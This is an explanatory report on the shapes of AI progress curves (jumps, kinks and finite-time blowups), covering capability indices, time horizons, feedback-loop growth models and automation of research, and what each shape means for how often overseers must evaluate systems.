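# Kinks and blowups in AI progress curves, and what each means for oversight

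## What jumps, kinks and blowups are

A progress curve for artificial intelligence (AI) plots what the best systems can do against the date. On a suitable scale, the curve is often close to a straight line, but it can depart from that line in several ways. In a *jump*, the level rises suddenly and progress then continues at its old slope. In a *kink*, the slope changes abruptly but the level has no break. In a *blowup*, growth accelerates so strongly that the mathematical curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Anyone who checks whether new systems are safe, such as a regulator or a company's safety team, needs to know which of these is happening, because the shape of the curve determines how much progress occurs between checks.

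### The yardsticks

AI ability has no natural unit. It is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. According to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach full marks and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of its uses.

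The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula that links them is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. Because it doesn't use release dates, it assumes nothing about how capability should change over time.

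The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only comparisons between models and changes in the slope of the trend are informative. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the frontier's rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

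The second yardstick is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its more than one hundred tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the AI six times on each task, fits a curve of success probability against human time, and reads off the duration at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%).

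The result is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is typically several times faster on tasks it can do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This makes it harder to tell whether the trend is a straight line or accelerating, because the newest and highest points are the ones needed to distinguish the two.

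*Effective compute* measures what goes into a model rather than how it performs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a developer learns to reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations, its effective compute rises tenfold for the same training compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The growth in efficiency is much less certain, with a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of around 50 times a year, with a range of 10 to 250.

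The definition also assumes that one efficiency figure holds at every scale, which may be false. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Effective compute is therefore a useful idea, but measurements of it are rather imprecise.

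### Why the scale is logarithmic

Time horizons and compute grow exponentially. On a linear axis, exponential growth looks flat for years and then steep near the right-hand edge, wherever the plot ends, so it always seems to have just taken off. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling has the same height. If X = X₀e^(kt), then ln X = ln X₀ + kt, which is a straight line with slope k. The doubling time is (ln 2)/k, so a quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months.

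The ECI needs no such conversion because it already behaves much like a logarithm. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings a year, and 6 points is a little over one. In the formulas below, y stands for an ECI score or for the logarithm of a time horizon or of effective compute.

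*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a fair objection to the choice of axis: modelling assumptions dictate the spacing of ECI scores. It adds that the acceleration of 2024, visible in both the ECI and the time horizon, may come from a measurement artefact common to both. The spacing objection is a strong reason not to read much into straightness, since stretching the axis smoothly will bend any straight line. It is a weaker objection to a kink, because a smooth stretch multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, which preserves their ratio. However, a change in the tests themselves around the break date could produce a kink on its own.

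### The shapes

The baseline is steady progress, y = a + bt, with level a at the start and slope b.

A jump of size J at date c changes the trend from y = a + bt to y = a + bt + J from c onwards. Dividing J by b gives the size of the jump in years of ordinary progress. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, measures technological discontinuities in the same unit.

A kink at date c multiplies the slope b by a factor m, called the slope ratio, so that y = a + bc + mb(t − c) from then on. After an upward kink, growth is still exponential, but faster.

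In a blowup, y goes to infinity at a date t*. The simplest formula is a hyperbola, y = u + v/(t* − t), where u and v are constants. The denominator approaches zero as t approaches t*.

The table follows four imaginary curves that start at 100 with a slope of 10 points a year.

| Year | Baseline | Jump of 10 points at year 2 | Kink at year 2, m = 2 | Blowup at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
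| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 112.5 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 120 | 133.3 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 140 | 175 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 300 |

The jump is ahead of the kink at year 2, level with it at 140 points at year 3, and behind it at year 4, so a reading at year 3 alone would not show which one had happened. Real events can also combine the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the arrival of reasoning models as both a one-off jump and a steeper trend.

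A blowup is still a blowup after taking logarithms. Suppose the underlying quantity follows X = C/(t* − t), with t* eight years away. X doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two years, the third takes one year, and the fourth takes six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into the eight years, so ln X goes to infinity on the same date as X.

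*Super-exponential growth* is easy to confuse with these shapes. It is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so it curves upwards on a logarithmic scale. Every blowup is super-exponential, but many super-exponential curves stay finite at every date. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) calls it a "Type I" growth explosion if the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any moment, and a "Type II" explosion if output becomes infinite in finite time.

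A curve that blows up can look like one that doesn't for a long while. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives two growth equations that differ only in whether a logarithm is squared. On the logarithmic scale, their solutions are y = e^t − 1, which never blows up, and y = tan t, which blows up at t = 1.57. Both start at zero with the same slope. At t = 1 the first is at 1.72 and the second at 1.56, so the curve that blows up is still lower. It overtakes the other only after about 70% of the time to its blowup has passed. By t = 1.5 it is at 14.1, and the other is at 3.5.

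An *S-curve* is growth that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. The standard version is the logistic equation, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, in which the proportional growth rate falls as X approaches K. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts as a straight line and later flattens, so its early part looks like the baseline. METR gives this as a reason not to fit S-curves to time horizons, because with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

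### Where the distinction comes from

The idea of runaway machine progress goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Such a feedback loop can produce a blowup, but it can also produce a milder acceleration or a fizzle, depending on how strongly each improvement helps with the next.

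Later writers called many such scenarios a "singularity". Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identified nine meanings of the word, three of which roughly match the shapes discussed here. "Infinite progress", where the rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time, is the blowup. "Inflexion point" is the middle of an S-curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration. "Phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organisation, which need not follow any particular curve. Sandberg lists the economist Robin Hanson's account of history under this meaning, as well as under others. Hanson describes a few eras of steady exponential growth with rapid shifts between them, which appear as a series of kinks on a logarithmic plot.

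Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, consider "infinite progress" plausible. The one possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, also accept that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. They think output could still resemble one of these curves for some time, until land, energy or some other limit constrains it.

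So a blowup model applies only to a stretch of the curve. It predicts that doublings will keep getting shorter in a particular pattern, which must fail by t*. Human population is the standard example. Several authors fitted it to a hyperbola and reported a good match with history, but the population has departed from that curve since about 1970. Sandberg compares the blowup to the infinities in theories of gravity, which physicists take as a sign of where a theory stops applying while still using it elsewhere. That seems right, but a blowup model still doesn't provide an estimate of how far up the curve the limit lies, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

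Debates about AI more often use the phrase "fast takeoff", which conflates the speed of the change, its continuity and its mathematical form. The glossary *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* shows how widely usage varies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that goes from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, first describes fast takeoff as dramatic change within days or hours, then identifies it mathematically with super-exponential or hyperbolic growth.

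A curve can have one of these properties without the others. A hyperbola with t* forty years away grows slowly for decades, while a kink with a slope ratio of 20 is very fast but never blows up. AISafety.info notes that the "slow" takeoff Christiano predicts ends in hyperbolic growth, so it is a blowup in this report's terms. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner, because AI starts contributing to AI development earlier. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* handles this better by asking separately whether growth will be roughly hyperbolic, whether there will be a sudden leap in capability, and how fast the economy will grow afterwards.

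### Why an overseer cares about the shape

Suppose an overseer examines the best available system once a year, and capability follows the imaginary curves in the table. On the baseline, each examination covers 10 points of new capability. A jump doubles that for one year only. After the kink, every year brings 20 points, and the overseer can restore the old coverage by examining systems twice as often. On the blowup curve, the yearly gains are 12.5, 21, 42 and 125 points. Examining systems twice a year would be enough in the second year but far too little by the fourth, and any shorter fixed interval would also fail a little later. Yet after the first year, the blowup curve is only 2.5 points above the baseline, a gap that an error of a few points in the index would hide.

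## When a feedback loop produces a blowup

Early readings don't reliably distinguish a blowup from steady progress, so it helps to look at the mechanism behind the curve. In most blowup models of AI, that mechanism is the feedback loop Good described, in which AI helps to build better AI. Whether the loop produces a blowup depends on how much each gain speeds up the next and how long each cycle takes.

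### The power law

The simplest model of such a loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

A is capability on an ordinary rather than logarithmic scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p is the strength of the feedback, so when capability doubles, progress becomes 2^p times as fast. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

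To solve the equation, move everything that contains A to one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides from the starting level A₀ gives, for any p except 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt

With p below 1, A grows as a power of time. It follows a straight line for p = 0 and a quadratic curve for p = ½. With p = 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A = A₀e^(kt). With p above 1, the left-hand side is 1/A^(p−1), and the right-hand side shrinks steadily until it reaches zero. At that moment A is infinite, and the date is

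t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

If p = 2, A₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. Capability reaches 2 after 6 months, 4 after another 3 months and 8 after another 1.5 months. The blowup time t* is one year.

Any exponent above 1 produces a blowup, even if it is only slightly above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so with p = 1.1 every doubling is about 7% shorter than the last. The first takes 8 months, compared with 8.3 months for an exponential with the same k, yet infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which puts t* at n, so the blowup comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

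The formula for t* is easier to read in terms of the growth rate at the start, g = kA₀^(p−1), which gives t* = 1/((p − 1)g). A forecaster who knows the current growth rate still needs p, and small errors in p matter a lot. For the same growth rate, the blowup is three times as far away if p = 1.05 as it is if p = 1.15. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) shows that a standard economic model of research gives p = 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. In that case, p is above 1 exactly when research returns (λ/β) are above 1, and estimates of that ratio vary.

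The exponent can also change when AI takes over from people. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to V, so dV/dt = V² and speed blows up. Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and tried weaker relationships between V and W. With V = W, growth is only exponential. With V = W², speed still blows up. That relationship would hold if both the number of computers and the power of each grew in proportion to knowledge.

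*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models a similar handover and estimates its timing. AI grows exponentially while human engineers design it, then follows dA/dt = kA² once it matches them as an engineer. If processor performance doubles every 18 months and humans start out 100 times ahead, the exponential phase lasts ten years and the blowup follows about 2.2 years later. The growth rate doesn't jump at the handover, because human and AI engineers are equally good at that point, so the curve starts to bend there without a kink. Kendiukhov offers the dates as an illustration. That caution is warranted because the factor of 100 rests on estimates of the brain's computing speed that span more than eleven orders of magnitude.

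### Between exponential growth and a blowup

In the power-law model, growth faster than exponential always ends in a blowup. That is a consequence of the formula, and there is no strong reason to expect real feedback to follow it exactly. A more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where the speed of progress can depend on capability in any way. Climbing a small distance dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

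t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges to a finite number, capability blows up at that date; otherwise, capability never becomes infinite. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. This condition requires f to stay positive, because progress would stop at any level where f fell to zero.

If f(A) = A log A, the feedback is stronger than proportional, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, so there is no blowup. Log A grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential. The table gives the length of successive doublings in months, with k = 1 per year. The curves start at A = 1, except the one for A log A, which starts at A = 2 because log 1 is zero and A would never grow from 1.

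| Doubling | p = ½ | p = 1 | A log A | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Second | 14.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Third | 19.9 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 28.1 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| Sum of all doublings | infinite | infinite | infinite | 12 |

Doubling times keep shrinking in the last two columns. For p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. For A log A, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no limit, so the curve never blows up. But the sum grows so slowly that a thousand doublings take just under seven years, and a million take just under fourteen. Shrinking doubling times therefore don't prove that a blowup is coming, but ruling one out is not much comfort either, given how high the curve gets in a decade.

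Sandberg's pair of curves, e^t − 1 and tan t on a logarithmic scale, shows that a small change in the growth rate can cause a blowup. Moravec obtained the first from a growth rate of x(1 + log x) and the second by squaring the logarithm, and only the second blows up. Multiplying a growth rate of A log A by log(log A), and then by further nested logarithms, gives triple exponentials, quadruple exponentials and so on, without a blowup. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 causes one.

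This leaves a narrow range of functions that produce faster-than-exponential growth without a blowup. Ord argues that a real loop could fall in this range if A and log A came from different sources. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A. Ord concedes that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily move a loop out of this range. The stronger case for super-exponential growth without a blowup is based on the time the loop takes.

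*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves theorems that match the blowup condition without requiring an exact growth law. If progress is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, capability blows up no later than the t* given above. (The paper prints another bound for a system that starts below the level at which the feedback takes hold, but it gives a negative time.) If progress is never faster than k(t)·φ(A), where k(t) now varies with time but stays bounded over any finite period, there is no blowup as long as the integral of 1/φ diverges. This rules out a blowup when φ(A) = A^p with p at or below 1.

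The proviso about k matters because capability may depend on other things that also grow. Kendiukhov gives the example of an economy Y and AI capability A that each grow at a rate proportional to the product YA. Each has an exponent of 1 in its own equation, but if both start at 1 with the same constant k, they stay equal. Each then follows dA/dt = kA² and blows up at t = 1/k. Jafari and colleagues bound the multiplier with physical limits on electric power, memory bandwidth and data transfer. Fixed limits of this kind rule out a blowup if the feedback from A is at most proportional, but not if software improvements alone give an exponent above 1.

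These proofs treat improvement as continuous. Jafari and colleagues define a discrete improvement step, but they derive their smooth equation by letting the time between steps shrink to zero.

### Loops that advance in rounds

A company that uses AI to build better AI has to design the new model, train it, test it and put it to work before the gain can feed into the next model. That cycle is one round, and its length is the generation time. Other loops have rounds too, such as designing a better chip and then manufacturing it. To model them, Ord replaces the smooth equation with

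A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is capability after n rounds.

If capability starts at A(0) = 1 and each one-year round adds f(A) = A², capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The smooth equation with k = 1 per year would have reached infinity at the end of the first year. With rounds, capability stays finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have passed and each adds a finite amount. This is also true for a steeper f. Even f(A) = e^A produces only a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller each round.

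Shortening the rounds brings the result closer to the smooth curve for a while. With quarterly rounds that each add A²/4, capability is 3.7 after one year and about 3,200 after two. There is still no blowup, but the difference might not matter to a safety team facing this curve.

The outcome changes if the generation time shrinks. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers do all the work of producing the next doubling. These systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into the four years before t*.

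*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a smooth model. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years at first, and its growth rate is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Steady spending adds artificial ones. If a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as much computing power as the whole human community of computer scientists, the model blows up in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and used the model only to argue that growth by a factor of 100 within 11 years was very likely.

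Ord's theorem gives the general rule for loops that advance in rounds. Capability blows up if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- Capability would pass every finite level if the rounds went on forever.

A blowup requires both conditions. If the rounds' total duration were infinite, only finitely many would happen before any given date, and if capability were bounded, even infinitely many rounds could not take it past a ceiling. Together the conditions are sufficient, because all the rounds finish by a fixed date and capability passes every level before then.

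Even an enormous gain per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no blowup even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to A in the nth round is enough for a blowup. But the theorem doesn't measure how alarming a curve is. If both curves start at A = 1, the first four rounds take a little over two years in either case. By then, A has 620 digits on the curve that never blows up and is about 3.1 on the one that does, whose t* is about a century away.

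The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time, which most charts of AI progress report. A loop that doubles capability in each one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-second round. If the generation time is fixed but each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero without a blowup. So a chart of falling doubling times can show that growth is super-exponential, but not that the rounds are getting shorter.

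It is hard to see how generation times could approach zero. Ord points out that the loops that could improve AI take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps rewriting its surrounding software without changing the model will probably run out of improvements quickly. Running many loops in parallel doesn't avoid the problem. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can't be faster than in a loop that always takes the minimum, and such a loop never blows up. By the same reasoning, a rule that set a minimum generation time would prevent a blowup.

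No physical process takes zero time, so the theorem excludes every literal blowup. It is more useful for showing where the smooth models fail. They may fit well while generation times are falling, but they stop fitting when those times approach their minimum. The growth in capability by then depends on how low the minimum is and how much each generation adds.

### How the choice of measure matters

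The speed of progress depends on what A measures and on the scale. For example, a chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so the same progress is roughly linear in Elo and exponential in strength.

A blowup is much less sensitive to the choice of measure, and taking logarithms doesn't remove it. More generally, if each of two measures must grow without limit whenever the other does, then either both blow up or neither does. Ord calls such measures similar. An overseer can therefore look for a blowup in effective compute or in its logarithm and get the same t*. Taking logarithms can remove super-exponential growth, however, because the logarithm of a double exponential is only an ordinary exponential.

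The value of p depends on the measure. If B = A², a loop with p = 2 in terms of A has an exponent of 1.5 in terms of B. If the score is the logarithm of A, the speed of progress rises exponentially with the score instead of following a power law. So estimates of p from different measures shouldn't be averaged or compared until they are converted to the same measure.

Some measures can go to infinity because of how they are defined. Suppose an AI system makes errors on 10% of the steps in its work, and this rate falls by 2 percentage points a year. The average number of steps between errors starts at 10, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in year 5. These numbers follow an exact hyperbola, although reliability only rose steadily from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that disappears under a better choice of coordinates. The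 first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of steps between errors. An infinite horizon would mean that a model completed tasks like those in METR's set with perfect reliability at any length. The model could still be poor at learning on the job or at original work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. Generation times also wouldn't have to shrink for the horizon to become infinite, because it measures the length of tasks, not the speed of research. So a blowup fitted to time horizons is weak evidence that the feedback loop is blowing up.

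Effective compute has a related weakness, because a blowup in it could end with AI that is superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but current training methods work best where a program can check the answers, and performance might level off where none can.

### A blowup that hits a floor

If generation times fall for a while and then stop falling, the curve goes through several phases. Ord describes the case in which each round multiplies capability by a constant factor:

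1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so this stretch is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens into the top of an S-curve.

Suppose capability in Solomonoff's example has been doubling every two years, and the rounds then shorten as before, except that none can take less than three months. Doublings finish after 24, 36, 42 and 45 months and then every three months. At month 48, where the original version blows up, capability is 32 times its starting level. From then on it grows sixteenfold a year. On a logarithmic axis, the new slope is eight times the old one, and the bend between them takes less than two years. On a chart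 that covers several decades, the bend would look like a slightly rounded kink.

This seems the most realistic outcome for a strong feedback loop, because it doesn't require generation time to shrink to zero. It does assume that each round improves capability by the same percentage. If new ideas get harder to find quickly enough, each round might add only a fixed amount, and capability would eventually rise in a straight line on an ordinary scale and flatten out on a logarithmic one. Progress could also reach a ceiling early. Ord lists limits on chips, on training data and on neural networks as a design, any of which could stop progress well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. If progress reached that ceiling before generation time reached its floor, the fast exponential would never appear.

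A kink is not necessarily safer than a blowup. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would produce a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord thinks this alone could bring many of the dangers people associate with a blowup.

### What measurements can settle

In the example with a three-month floor, the curve is identical to the original blowup for the first 45 months. Someone who measured capability perfectly up to that point would see four doublings, each taking half as long as the one before, but couldn't tell from the curve whether the fifth would take six weeks or three months. More generally, any finite stretch of data fits both a blowup and no blowup, because the blowup condition and the condition on generation times both depend on what happens all the way to infinity. Growth can be slow in one range of capability and much faster in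 a later one, or the reverse.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose to estimate p over a moving window, as the slope of log(dA/dt) against log A, and to test whether it is above 1. If the test doesn't find p above 1, and a separate ceiling on growth meets the condition in their theorems, they would certify that no blowup is possible. The theorems are sound, but the data can't support that certificate, because both the exponent and the ceiling come from a limited range of capability and neither is guaranteed to hold beyond it.

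The estimate also depends on where zero is on the scale. A capability of e^t grows exponentially and has an exponent of 1. Adding 1 to every score raises the measured exponent at the start to 2, even though the progress is the same. Jafari and colleagues set zero at the capability level on a chosen reference date, so a different date would give a different exponent.

Noise also makes it hard to tell whether the exponent p is above 1. Their formula for the number of measurements implies that detecting a p of 1.1 with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection would take about 155 independent measurements, if measured growth rates scatter by around 50% and the logarithm of capability has a standard deviation of 1. With 50 measurements, the test would miss a true p of 1.1 more often than not, so failing to find p above 1 would not show that it is below 1.

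Randomness in progress itself has a similar effect. When Kendiukhov added random shocks to dA/dt = kA² and simulated it many times with the same settings, explosive growth began after about 26 periods in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third. In some runs it hadn't begun after 200. Large shocks also made the hyperbola look like an exponential. Kendiukhov adds that an exponential can't be mistaken for a hyperbola. That seems too strong, because a chance streak of positive shocks would raise an exponential's growth rate for a while.

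Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for a blowup and one below 1 as evidence against, and suggests also checking whether the exponent is rising or falling. Generation times may be more informative, because engineers can ask in advance how far a training run or a chip production cycle could be shortened. Outsiders mostly lack these figures, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report them, separately for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

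## What causes jumps and kinks

A progress curve can also change abruptly without a feedback loop, usually because developers have changed what they put into AI or found a new way to use it.

### Inputs and new methods

By Epoch AI's best guesses, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, or 1.7 powers of ten. If the leading developers spent ten times as much on training this year as they otherwise would, and spending then grew at its old rate from that higher level, the curve would jump by one power of ten and continue at its old slope. The jump would equal about seven months of ordinary progress.

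A kink requires a lasting change in an input's growth rate. If from now on training compute grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, effective compute would grow 100-fold a year, or two powers of ten. The slope ratio would be only about 1.2, because more than half of the original slope comes from better algorithms and data.

A jump that builds up slowly can look like a kink. If the tenfold increase in spending takes three years, the curve is steeper for those three years and then returns to its old slope. Budgets may show earlier than the curve that the steeper slope is temporary, since a developer that already spends most of its money on computing can't keep raising that share.

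Research effort, by contrast, changes the speed of progress. When a company doubles its research staff, its models start improving faster, without an immediate jump. So a one-off rise in research effort starts as a kink. If ideas get harder to find, the extra steepness fades, and the curve may end up parallel to its old path but higher, like a jump spread over many years.

A new method can cause a jump and a kink together. Reasoning models are the obvious example. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them use more computation on each question. The first use of such a method brings an immediate gain, which is the jump. It also gives developers a new way to use computing power, and scaling that up can steepen the curve afterward, which is the kink. If reinforcement learning starts with 1% of the training budget, developers can expand it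 almost a hundredfold by moving money from other parts of training, and further as the budget itself grows. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so some of the extra slope should be temporary.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies by a research group on the future of AI, found that the record temperature for superconduction had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast as before. Neither change could be predicted from the old trend, and physicists had understood the accepted theory to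 rule out superconduction above about 30 degrees.

### How gradual automation bends the curve

Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a research project, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and works s times as fast as they did. The project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the AI is extremely fast, f/s is close to zero and the factor is close to 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

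| Share automated | Speed with near-instant AI | Speed with AI 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | unlimited | 10 |

If AI does automated tasks almost instantly, a new model that raises the automated share of research work from 10% to 15% speeds up research by 6%. A model that raises it from 90% to 95% doubles the speed. Both add five percentage points, but only the second would cause a visible kink in the capability curve.

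The same thing happens when the automated share rises steadily instead of in steps. At ten points a year, research runs at twice its original speed after five years, five times after eight and ten times after nine. The formula gives an infinite speed in year ten because it treats automated work as taking no time. If AI does that work ten times as fast as people, research speed levels off at ten times the original.

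The calculation also assumes that tasks are done one after another in fixed proportions, and that nobody moves to other tasks when some are automated. Suppose instead that 90 engineers write code while 10 colleagues run experiments at the same time, and every result needs both. If all the coding is automated and the engineers stay idle, results come no faster, because the experiments still finish at the old rate. If the engineers can all run experiments instead, the pace rises tenfold, provided they have enough computers. A shortage could slow the work considerably.

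When tasks do come one after another, redirecting effort can raise the speedup above 1/(1 − f). At 90% automation, the people whose work AI has taken over can help with the remaining tenth, or automated analysis can replace some of the slow experiments. If either halves the remaining time, research goes 20 times faster instead of 10. Automation can also create work. If people must spend 5% of the project's original time checking what the AI did, the speedup falls from 10 to 6.7.

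Near full automation, a small error in estimating f causes a large error in the estimated speed. Raising f from 98% to 99% raises the speed from 50 times to 100 times, and a survey of researchers is unlikely to be that precise. Measuring the human time that each project still needs would be better.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for past jumps, which it calls discontinuities, and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

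The researchers counted a jump of more than ten years' progress as a substantial discontinuity and one of more than 100 years' as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Across 38 trends in about 21 areas, they found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, across 12 of the trends. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a rough upper bound for similar technologies.

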